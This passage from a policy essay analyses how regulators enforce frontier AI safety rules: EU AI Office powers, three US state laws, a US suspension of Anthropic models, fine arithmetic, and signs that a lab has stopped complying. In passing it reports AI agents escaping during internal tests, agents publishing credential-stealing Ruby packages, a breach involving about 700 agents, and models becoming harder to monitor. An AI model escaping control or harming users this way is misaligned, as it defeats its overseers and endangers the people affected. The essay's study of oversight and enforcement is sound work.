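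The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order", and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October the AI Office sent formal requests to both labs after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This is the clearest case so far of the office escalating because dialogue had not produced enough.

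Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission sent more questions in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

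If a case opens in January, it will start about six months after the labs disclosed the incidents. OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since those disclosures. A regulator that escalates one step every two or three months may be quick by the standards of European competition law, but a lab will usually have released a newer model before the regulator escalates again.

Access to models is the one area where the new powers may already have changed a lab's behaviour. The AI Office had struggled for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Before August, Regnier said, according to IAPP, that the Commission would ensure it received access, if needed, once its powers began. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The timing suggests that the approaching powers helped, but Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before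 August, so it might have cooperated anyway.

### The steps nobody has used

In July 2026, the European Commission adopted procedural rules for the upper steps in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Under these rules, it can demand every level of access that a lab's own employees have, including to the model's weights. It can also make the lab switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators did, so that the lab can't learn which tests to prepare for.

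If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the lab or any other AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. Because the Commission chooses the experts, they do not depend on the lab for their next job. The auditors in Gujarat became much more truthful under a similar arrangement.

The same rules offer an answer to critics who think a regulator should start near the top of the pyramid when the possible harm is catastrophic. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence, at first sight, shows a breach of the Act. It does not have to work through the lower levels first. But it does need an apparent breach, and a lab that had run every required test and was about to release a dangerous model anyway might not have breached the Act.

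Fines take longer because the Commission must first open proceedings, send the lab its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and share its evidence. The lab can then go to court. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal action, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. These rules make it hard for a lab to escape a fine by stalling, but they also allow a long delay, and a racing lab cares much less about a fine it might pay in 2031 than about a launch next month.

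Two of the middle steps, structured dialogue and binding commitments, look more useful. Before ordering a lab to do something, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the lab can offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and reopen a closed case if the lab breaks them. This process would suit a lab that objects to how the AI Office reads a rule but is prepared to reduce the risk in another way.

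The Commission can also fine a lab for refusing access to a model, or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request, without first proving that the lab broke a safety duty. It could therefore fine a lab for answering the AI Office the way OpenAI allegedly answered California's subpoenas. That offence would be far easier to prove than that a weapons test was too weak.

### What the AI Office can find out

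Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates frontier models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the whole AI Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two counts probably describe the same unit at different times. By either count, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. When Anthropic paused some of its training this summer, it moved about four times as many engineers to security and related work as the unit has staff.

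The unit has some outside support. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford University and a confidential whistleblower tool. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said the EU aimed to have extra capacity for testing models by 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The research on American workplaces suggests extra staff could matter more than a higher limit on fines.

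For now, the Commission's AI Office relies heavily on what labs tell it. Foo (2026) quotes officials as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the July 2026 incidents before disclosing them publicly. So Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a corporate blog seems true of the Parliament but not of the Commission.

OpenAI did not report an earlier incident to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. In May its agents flooded a public library of code for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Outside researchers made the incident public in September.

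OpenAI may have had a legal reason. The AI Act requires labs to report serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, a lab would not have to report even the Hugging Face breach, which involved roughly 700 AI agents. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

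The reporting rule is unclear here, which supports the argument that labs are willing but unable to comply. A lab's lawyer could honestly conclude that the company had no duty to report, and better guidance would help. But an unsure lab could have reported the incident anyway, since under the EU code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests going further and protecting labs from sanctions for incidents they report, as aviation regulators do. That would encourage openness, but if the protection were too broad, a lab could escape the penalty for a deliberate breach by reporting it.

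The first formal case may also depend on how far the Act's exemption for research extends, which is unclear. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both escaped during internal tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission may argue that the labs failed to assess the risks properly, while legal experts doubt the Act reaches that far. Losing on this point would damage the AI Office's position, because there are so few labs that all of them would learn that their internal testing was beyond its reach. A case about an incomplete answer would be safer, but it would show less about how the office would treat a skipped safety test.

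### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has much milder penalties. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law has no provision for taking a model off the market.

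SB 53 also gives officials little information about what happens inside a lab. The Institute for Law & AI points out that three of its four types of critical incident require physical harm to have already happened. A developer would have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone died or was injured as a result. The catastrophic category starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A required report can be a "short and plain" description, and the law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand a technical investigation.

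These gaps may explain why the attorney general relied on unfair competition and public nuisance laws when he sued OpenAI in November. Those laws let a court order a company to change its conduct, which SB 53 does not. A California executive order, N-9-26, also directs state officials to recommend a broader definition of critical incidents that would include losses of control like the one at OpenAI.

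New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers above the same revenue threshold. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for developers.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, an American law firm, explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a lab had skipped a test without disclosing it. How often that happens will probably depend on who picks and pays the auditor, as it did in Gujarat.

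Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws until the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and all three states have continued with theirs. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This probably makes a simple ban on state laws less likely, but Congress could still replace them with federal rules, which several labs have requested.

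According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. Unlike a single fine, a daily penalty gives a lab a reason to finish a late test quickly.

### Washington's order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports. The department used its power over exports to impose the suspension, which lasted until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but released one version to the public on 9 July.

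These events show that a government can temporarily withdraw a large lab's models, at least when it treats the matter as one of national security. They seem to contradict the idea that no government would dare to use the top of the pyramid against such a lab. The government removed a leading company's best models within days, the company obeyed, and customers coped for 19 days, presumably by switching to older models or to rivals. European users lost access too, and the Commission said it was assessing the practical consequences for them.

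But a sanction deters a breach only if a lab is more likely to suffer it after a breach than after complying. The earlier test, p × F ≥ G, assumed that a lab that complied would face no sanction at all. Without that assumption, the test becomes:

(p₁ − p₀) × F ≥ G

A sanction deters a breach only if its cost to the lab, multiplied by the amount the breach raises the chance of the sanction, exceeds the gain from the breach. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, half of it from the models it would have to withdraw. Nineteen days without them would cost it about $1.3 billion. If it thinks the chance of withdrawal is 10 per cent whatever it does, the threat gives it no extra reason to run a weapons test. The threat would outweigh a $500 million gain only if the breach raised the chance of withdrawal by more than about 38 percentage points. Likewise, in Scholz's model, raising sanctions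 equally for every firm did not make cooperation any easier to sustain.

The federal government has published little that would help a lab estimate p₁ or p₀. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

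The June action shows that the government can use drastic power, but it is not the top of a working enforcement pyramid. A lab watching Anthropic would learn to stay on good terms with officials and show them new models early. That could make models safer if officials test them well, but it could also teach labs that friendly relations matter more than careful testing. The federal government also has no published middle steps, such as a warning or a moderate fine, that would let a lab correct a mistake before losing its models.

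### Ten minutes of revenue, or eleven days

A developer with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. If a breach were worth $500 million to it and it saw a 25 per cent chance of a sanction, the penalty would have to be $2 billion to deter it. The table compares the penalties with that figure.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it | Share of $2 billion |
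|---|---|---|---|
| California's highest fine for one violation, or New York's for a first | $1 million | About 10 minutes | 0.05% |
| New York's highest fine for a later violation | $3 million | About 32 minutes | 0.15% |
| Schatz and Warner's proposed fine, after 30 days | $7.5 million | About 79 minutes | 0.4% |
| EU's highest fine | $1.5 billion | About 11 days | 75% |

The state fines would not deter a lab that had calculated the value of a launch. Even if the lab were certain to pay, a $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million, and prosecutors would need to prove 500 separate violations to match a gain of $500 million. The fines may still work on a lab that has been careless, as tiny fines did in American workplaces. A public finding that a lab had broken a safety law could also do it far more harm with customers and recruits than the fine would.

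The EU's fine is large enough to matter, but if the lab sees a 25 per cent chance of paying it, the expected loss from a $1.5 billion fine is $375 million, which is $125 million too little. A one-in-three chance would be enough if the lab had to pay at once, but if payment came three years later, the chance would have to be about 65 per cent at the discount rate Scholz used. The Commission would then need roughly an 87 per cent chance of success at each of three stages, which are finding the breach, acting on it and winning in court. The 3 per cent is also a maximum, which a regulator may hesitate to impose in its first case.

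An order restricting the model could close the gap. Suppose the developer earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU, or about $34 million a day. If the Commission fined it the full 3 per cent and also kept its models off the European market for 15 days, the developer would lose about $2 billion, provided its customers did not switch to its older models. The threat to restrict a model may therefore add more than the fine does, especially since the developer would lose the revenue immediately.

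The maximum fine rises with turnover, so it is weakest against fast-growing firms that are behind in the race. Scholz and Rhee found that firms falling behind their peers were also the most likely to break the law. A challenger with $2 billion in turnover might gain as much as the leader from releasing a model three weeks early, yet it would face a fine of at most $60 million. The cap's €15 million minimum makes a difference only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Against the challenger, the Commission would have to rely mainly on orders to restrict or withdraw a model.

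### Who would back the regulator

Nearly all the labs the Commission might punish are American, so any large fine could become a trade dispute. After the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation. The Commission still punished American companies after the threat. Fortune (2026) noted that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before the AI Office's powers began.

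Those cases involved advertising and other established businesses, where European officials have years of experience and many domestic supporters. Frontier AI is a harder case, because European companies want the newest models and have few local alternatives. The government would also be asking voters to accept a loss now to prevent a harm that may never happen. But this summer's incidents gave people a concrete reason to care. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of steps, including fines and removal from the market.

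The American elections may help the EU a little. According to the Financial Times, EU officials hope that a weakened president and voters' anger at technology companies will make a global agreement on AI more likely. But the president keeps much of his power over trade, so a lab with allies in the White House could still reasonably expect help. Because the US government itself withdrew Anthropic's models, it would find it awkward to argue that no government should ever take an American model off the market, though it might still object to a foreign government doing so.

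The states face less pressure from abroad but more from the industry at home. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and labs and their executives have put large sums into state politics. This is partly why the remaining laws are mild, which makes them easier to enforce, because a governor would risk little politically by defending a $1 million fine. The federal government had ample political backing for its order to Anthropic because it acted on its own authority, but that backing could disappear if officials changed their minds about a company.

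### The skipped weapons test under each regime

The three regimes would handle the missing weapons test differently. In Europe, a lab that has signed the code must send the AI Office a report on its model, so officials should notice quite early that the result is missing. They could ask for it, and the record since August suggests they would send a formal request if the answer was poor. The Commission could then order the test or restrict the model until the lab had run it, but a lab has less reason to expect this because the Commission has not yet done either to anyone.

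California could act if the lab's own framework had promised the test. If nobody was hurt, the lab would probably have no incident to report, so officials might depend on a whistleblower to find out. The fine would be at most $1 million for the violation, and the lab could then revise its framework, as long as it published the change. New York would be in much the same position. In Illinois, an auditor might discover the missing test starting in 2028, but by then the lab would probably have replaced the model several times.

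If the lab had given federal officials the model 30 days before release and the officials ran the weapons test themselves, they might find the problem first and could then stop the release. But the lab would not know in advance which result the officials considered unacceptable, or whether skipping its own test would count against it.

A result that managers had suppressed would be harder to find from the lab's paperwork. The Commission could instead test the model with the same access as the lab's employees, and might discover the danger that way. It would need evaluators who knew how to test a new frontier model for weapons risks, and the AI Office would have to send them before many people were using the model.

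## Signs that a lab's attitude to compliance has changed

The AI Office has little more than one safety specialist for each company, so it can't examine every new model closely. It has to decide which labs need a closer look and notice when a lab it has been helping no longer intends to comply. Such a lab has changed its compliance stance, which is its settled attitude to a rule and its regulator. Outsiders can only infer that stance from what the lab does over time.

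### Five attitudes to a regulator

The Australian psychologist Valerie Braithwaite uses the term "motivational postures" for the ways people position themselves towards an authority. She and her colleagues found four of them among the directors of Australian nursing homes, and she added a fifth, game-playing, from her research on taxpayers. *Regulating Aged Care* (2016) illustrates the five with a regulator who wants a nursing home to jump over a bar. The table applies them to a lab that has to run the weapons test.

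| Posture | Attitude | What a lab might do |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Shares the regulator's aim | Runs the test, notices that it misses one kind of weapon, and adds another test that nobody asked for |
| Capitulation | Does as it is told without caring much why | Runs exactly the test on the list and doesn't improve it until an official complains |
| Resistance | Openly opposes the regulator's power or how it uses it | Tells officials that the test measures nothing useful and proposes a different one |
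| Disengagement | No longer cares what the regulator thinks | Misses the deadline, ignores the letters and releases the model |
| Game-playing | Studies the rules to find ways around them | Calls the launch a "preview", so that a duty covering "releases" does not apply |

Capitulation is easy to mistake for commitment. Managers who capitulate meet the standard when an inspector comes and then stop trying, so their compliance rises and falls with inspections. Most American nursing-home managers behaved this way, provided that other homes had to meet the same standard and the payment system covered the cost. A lab that complies only if its rivals do would have much the same attitude.

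A lab that argues loudly with the AI Office may be more likely to come into compliance than one that stops replying. In *Defiance in taxation and governance*, Valerie Braithwaite reports that compliance improved at nursing homes with resistant directors when those directors saw the inspectors as cooperative. She concludes that a regulator can sometimes answer resistance with help rather than retaliation. Where directors had disengaged, compliance got worse whatever the inspectors did. Fair treatment did not win these people over either, although a believable threat to close them down sometimes worked.

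Large companies can also hide their resistance. American nursing-home chains taped the meetings at which inspectors gave their findings, and told off managers they heard arguing with the inspectors. Labs employ professionals to deal with governments, so an official can learn very little about a lab's willingness to comply from how polite its representatives are.

### Why sorting labs into types would fail

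The research on postures began as a test of Kagan and Scholz's three images of the offending firm: the amoral calculator, the incompetent manager and the political citizen. The researchers expected nursing-home inspectors to distinguish the three, but found little evidence that they did. Inspectors placed homes on a single scale from "bad apple" to "good apple", with calculating and incompetent homes together at the bad end, and seemed to think the two motives were hard for anyone to separate.

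This is a serious problem for any policy that treats labs as willing but unable to comply, because the policy depends on distinguishing labs that can't comply from labs that have calculated they are better off not complying. The finding concerns how inspectors think, so the two kinds of home may still have differed. But these inspectors visited the homes and met the managers, and an official who mostly reads documents from a lab would probably do no better.

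The directors did not fit fixed types either. They could hold several postures at once, and one could strengthen while the others stayed the same. Organisations were also divided. In many American nursing homes, one nurse recorded residents' conditions for payment purposes and became a specialist in game-playing, while her colleagues looked after the residents.

Being under investigation also changes attitudes. *Regulating Aged Care* reports that all five postures became stronger during a crackdown on tax schemes. A lab under investigation might become more careful and more defensive at the same time, so a regulator needs a record of how the lab behaved beforehand. The regulator can then ask whether the lab treats a particular duty differently than it did a year ago, which is easier to answer than what kind of company the lab is.

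### What makes a sign informative

A good sign is one that a lab would lose something by faking. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people with a known reason to mislead can't make others believe them just by telling the truth. A lab that wants fewer inspections has such a reason. A costly signal is a statement or action that the sender would lose something by backing down from, and CSET describes four kinds. A lab can bind itself with a public promise, spend money it can't recover on a testing facility, agree to continuing checks that it pays for in instalments, or take on an expense that it may later recover, such as investing in models that are easier to interpret.

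Continuing checks are probably the most useful of these for noticing a change. A testing facility shows what the lab wanted when it built it, and a promise the lab can rewrite commits it to little. But a lab that accepts continuing checks takes on the burden again with every release, and one that has lost interest in complying will want to stop. Rivals need this evidence too. Brundage points out in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that competitors want to know others are taking precautions, so that they don't have to cut corners to keep up.

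A lab would not fake a sign that its attitude to compliance was getting worse, but it might hide one, so the best warning signs are those that are hard to hide.

A sign must also appear before the harm does, so an accident comes too late. An accident is also weaker evidence of a changed attitude than it seems, because a disaster can happen even in a nursing home whose director is skilled and committed.

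Finally, the sign should be much more likely if the lab's attitude to compliance has changed than if it has not. Suppose 90 per cent of labs that no longer intend to comply lobby against new rules, and so do 80 per cent of labs that still intend to. A regulator that sees a lab lobbying then learns almost nothing about whether the lab intends to comply.

### Seven signs and their innocent explanations

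The staff, computing power and time that a lab devotes to safety are a useful sign only relative to the number of models it releases. Suppose a lab had 100 testers and released four models last year, and now has 120 testers and releases twelve. It can truthfully report that the team has grown, although the number of testers per release has fallen from 25 to 10. An innocent explanation is automation, which OpenAI gave for its shorter safety reviews. To check this, a separate team could repeat a sample of the tests more slowly. If that team finds nothing the quick tests missed, the lab has probably become more efficient. Parker and Nielsen also suggest asking whether compliance is part of a firm's business model or an afterthought. It looks like an afterthought if a safety test always gets whatever days remain before launch.

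The most direct test of whether a lab is willing but unable to comply is whether it closes a known gap once it receives help and money. If the lab lacked a method and officials provide one, it should soon start using it. If nothing changes, the lab probably chose to remain unable, though the problem may have been harder than anyone expected, or a new model may have made the method useless. To distinguish these cases, the regulator can agree on milestones with the lab before the help begins, and later check who worked on the problem and for how long. A team that tried and failed will have far more records of failed experiments than a team that managers moved to other work.

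A lab may also loosen a commitment just before a release that the commitment would have blocked. This can be innocent, because staff may have noticed while preparing the release that the old rule measured the wrong thing. Dated drafts would show whether they proposed the change before or after they saw the test results. The regulator could also ask the lab to keep the old rule for this release and apply the new one from the next model. A lab that mainly wanted a better rule could accept this more easily than one that mainly wanted to launch, though a lab that sincerely thought the old rule was pointless might also refuse.

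Slower or narrower answers to a regulator are harder to interpret, because the questions may have become more difficult. The AI Office called its first formal request a "simple request for information", but Mätzler writes it was not so simple. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, so several departments may have had to contribute. A lab that expects a lawsuit will also have lawyers check every sentence. An official could instead ask for a single existing document, such as the log of one test. A lab that takes weeks to copy it is probably stalling, though a new analysis might take that long.

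Every company has the right to ask a court what a rule means, and a lab that resists a rule by suing may later cooperate. A challenge to a basic duty, such as giving officials any documents at all, is more worrying than a dispute about one definition. The regulator can check whether the lab obeys the rule while it waits for a judgment, and whether it raised its objection before officials found a breach.

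Staff who criticise a lab's safety work may lose their projects or their jobs. But labs reorganise often, and some critics would have left anyway. An examiner with access to personnel records could compare critics with colleagues in similar jobs. If 6 of 20 critics (30 per cent) left within a year, compared with 15 per cent of their colleagues, that might suggest retaliation, but a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The examiner should also find out whether anyone dealt with the problems the critics had raised.

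Outside evaluators' access is the easiest sign to record, because officials can note how many days evaluators had with each model and what they could see. A lab might reduce access for security reasons, since each additional outsider increases the risk of theft. If that is the reason, the lab should be willing to let evaluators work on its own premises and machines, and should have placed similar limits on its commercial partners. The AI Office has begun to ask about evaluators' access. Bot Mutiny quotes Virkkunen as saying that its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered external evaluation, security and how the labs monitor people's use of the models.

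A regulator should also record favourable signs. For example, DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities.

### How much one sign should change a regulator's mind

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a lab has stopped intending to run the weapons test properly, then learns that the lab's testing time per release has fallen sharply. Suppose also that such a fall occurs at 60 per cent of labs whose attitude has changed and 15 per cent of labs whose attitude has not. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI labs.

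Of 1,000 labs like this one, 100 would have changed, and 60 of those would show the sign. So would 135 of the 900 unchanged labs. A lab that shows the sign therefore has a 60 in 195 chance of having changed, or about 31 per cent. That is about three times the regulator's initial estimate of 10 per cent, but the lab is still more likely to be unchanged.

Odds make it easier to add further signs:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if changed ÷ chance of the sign if unchanged)

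The odds start at 1 to 9, and the sign multiplies them by 60 ÷ 15, or 4, giving 4 to 9. A second, independent sign of the same strength multiplies them by 4 again, giving 16 to 9, or a 64 per cent chance.

| What the regulator learns | Chance that the stance has changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One check, and the sign is absent | 5% |
| One sign | 31% |
| Two signs from the same event | 35% |
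| Two independent signs | 64% |
| Three independent signs | 88% |

Signs that share a cause are not independent. If the head of testing falls ill, testing time may fall and answers to the regulator may slow down in the same month. Suppose that once testing time has fallen, answers also slow down at 90 per cent of labs whose attitude has changed and 75 per cent of labs whose attitude has not. The slower answers multiply the odds of a changed attitude by only 1.2, raising its probability from 31 to 35 per cent. Treating the two signs as independent would wrongly give 64 per cent.

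A regulator can also mislead itself by looking for many signs and remembering only the ones it finds. If each of the seven signs independently has a 15 per cent chance of appearing at an unchanged lab, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one will appear. The 31 per cent figure is correct only if the regulator checked for only one sign. If it checked for all seven and found only one, it should be less suspicious than when it started, because the other six were absent.

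The calculation changes again if every lab shows the same sign at once. Suppose all five leading labs cut their testing time in the month after one of them releases a much better model. The sign might then appear at 75 per cent of labs whose attitude has changed and 50 per cent of those whose attitude has not, so it would raise the chance that any one lab has changed only from 10 to about 14 per cent. The most likely cause is the race. It may have made all five less willing to comply, but punishing one of them would leave the other four under the same pressure. A rule that delays every release until the lab has a valid test result would be a better response.

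### Who could see these signs

The public can see a lawsuit or a rewritten safety framework, but not how long testers had or what happened after a worrying result. Even with its formal powers, the EU AI Office may not learn how a lab reached its decisions. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that labs make important choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as choices. It proposes a public classification that would make these choices visible while leaving labs free to decide how to make them. The regulator would then at least know if a lab that used to test until its results settled down now stops after four days.

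Closer monitoring may itself improve compliance. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 heads of nursing homes and compared their answers with official records. Homes complied somewhat better when their heads thought the authorities were likely to detect a breach, but the expected likelihood and severity of punishment made no difference. Nursing homes are small, though, and faced only a narrow range of sanctions.

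Peter Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* recommends giving officials standing access to information inside labs and discretion to act on it. This kind of supervision developed in banking, where supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and can look at a new product before customers do. Wills proposes a law that would forbid companies to train models above a certain size unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would at first collect reports and pass on good safety practices. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

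Supervision suits this problem because most of the seven signs involve change over time. A supervisor who has attended a lab's launch meetings for a year would notice when testers stopped speaking in them. The same supervisor could help the lab if it lacks a method and investigate if it is hiding a result, without deciding in advance which is the case.

Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, supervision could work, and the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Frontier developers are also few enough for close supervision to be practical. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five labs would need 75 to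 100 people, about twice as many as the AI Office's whole safety unit.

Wills acknowledges several risks, including that supervisors may become too friendly with a lab they might later work for, since labs can pay much higher salaries than governments. Bank regulators try to prevent this by moving supervisors between companies and making them wait before they can work for one they supervised. But a new supervisor won't remember that the lab used to answer questions in two days, so the regulator needs good written records. Examining the same issue at several labs together would also help, and would show whether a change was confined to one lab.

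Discretion can also become arbitrary, since an official who disliked a lab could treat any of the seven signs as proof of bad faith. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the signs and checks in advance and giving written reasons for each decision. Labs would then know what to imitate, which is another reason to prefer signs that are hard to fake.

Supervisors could also leak secrets, and hackers might target them for what they know. Supervisors could inspect a model's weights on the lab's premises instead of taking a copy, but they would still leave with a lot of valuable knowledge.

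Two current proposals would introduce some supervision. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. In the United States, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government examine developers and accredit private verifiers. Developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and the government could order a special examination if it had cause for concern. In the final phase, the government would also assign verifiers to developers, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

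Even a supervisor working inside the lab might miss a decision that two managers made in a private conversation. The staff who had to carry it out would know about it, so a regulator also needs a channel for whistleblowers. The Commission already has a confidential one. A tester who saw managers set aside a dangerous result could use it to tell the AI Office which file to ask for.

Whistleblowers may be mistaken or have a grievance, so a regulator should treat a report as a reason to look for evidence. Protecting whistleblowers is difficult in a small industry. If only six people knew about a result, a request for that exact file would help managers identify the source. To avoid this, the regulator could request the same kind of record from every lab, or ask for a whole year's test results at once. If the file confirms the report, the file and the report count as one sign, because they concern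 the same event. An absence of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, especially at a lab whose critics have recently lost their jobs.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a regulator needs to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the chance that the lab's stance has changed, B the harm that a step would prevent if it has, and C the harm the step would do if it has not. The step is worth taking if:

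p × B ≥ (1 − p) × C

An outside examination might do 1 unit of harm to a lab whose attitude has not changed and prevent 4 units of harm at one whose attitude has. The regulator should order it once p, the probability that the lab has changed, reaches 20 per cent, so one sign is enough. Holding up all the lab's releases might do 3 units of harm to an unchanged lab and prevent 3 at a changed one. In that case p must reach 50 per cent, and the regulator would need two independent signs.

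| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| No sign | Give guidance and make routine checks |
| One sign | Ask for an explanation, have an outsider check it, and keep helping |
| Two independent signs | Stop relying on the lab's own account, and allow no release until outsiders have repeated the main tests |
| Three independent signs, or a proven lie to the regulator | Open a formal case and keep outside examiners in place after it ends |

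These steps are meant to find out what is happening and limit the danger in the meantime. A fine should still require proof of a breach, however many of the signs a lab shows. A dangerous test result should stop a release even if the lab's attitude is excellent.

The regulator also needs to know when to relax. If a check confirms the innocent explanation for a sign, the regulator should stop counting that sign at once and tell the lab. If a resistant lab wins the argument about a rule, the regulator should change the rule. Otherwise it should step down more slowly than it stepped up, because a clean check is weaker evidence than a sign. In the worked example, 40 per cent of changed labs would pass any one check, so a pass only about halves the odds that a lab has changed. After two signs, it would take four independent passes to bring the probability of change from 64 per cent back below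 10 per cent.

Stepping down can also be hard because, as Baldwin and Black note, severe sanctions can damage the relationship that gentler methods depend on. Praise may help repair it. Nursing homes improved more after visits from inspectors who praised them often, and *Regulating Aged Care* recommends praising a firm as the regulator moves back down the pyramid. It advises against paying firms to return to compliance, since a firm could then break a rule to collect the reward for obeying it again.

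A lab that has merely capitulated will pass the checks it expects, so at least one of the four checks should be unannounced. At least one should also cover a release the lab badly wanted to make on time.
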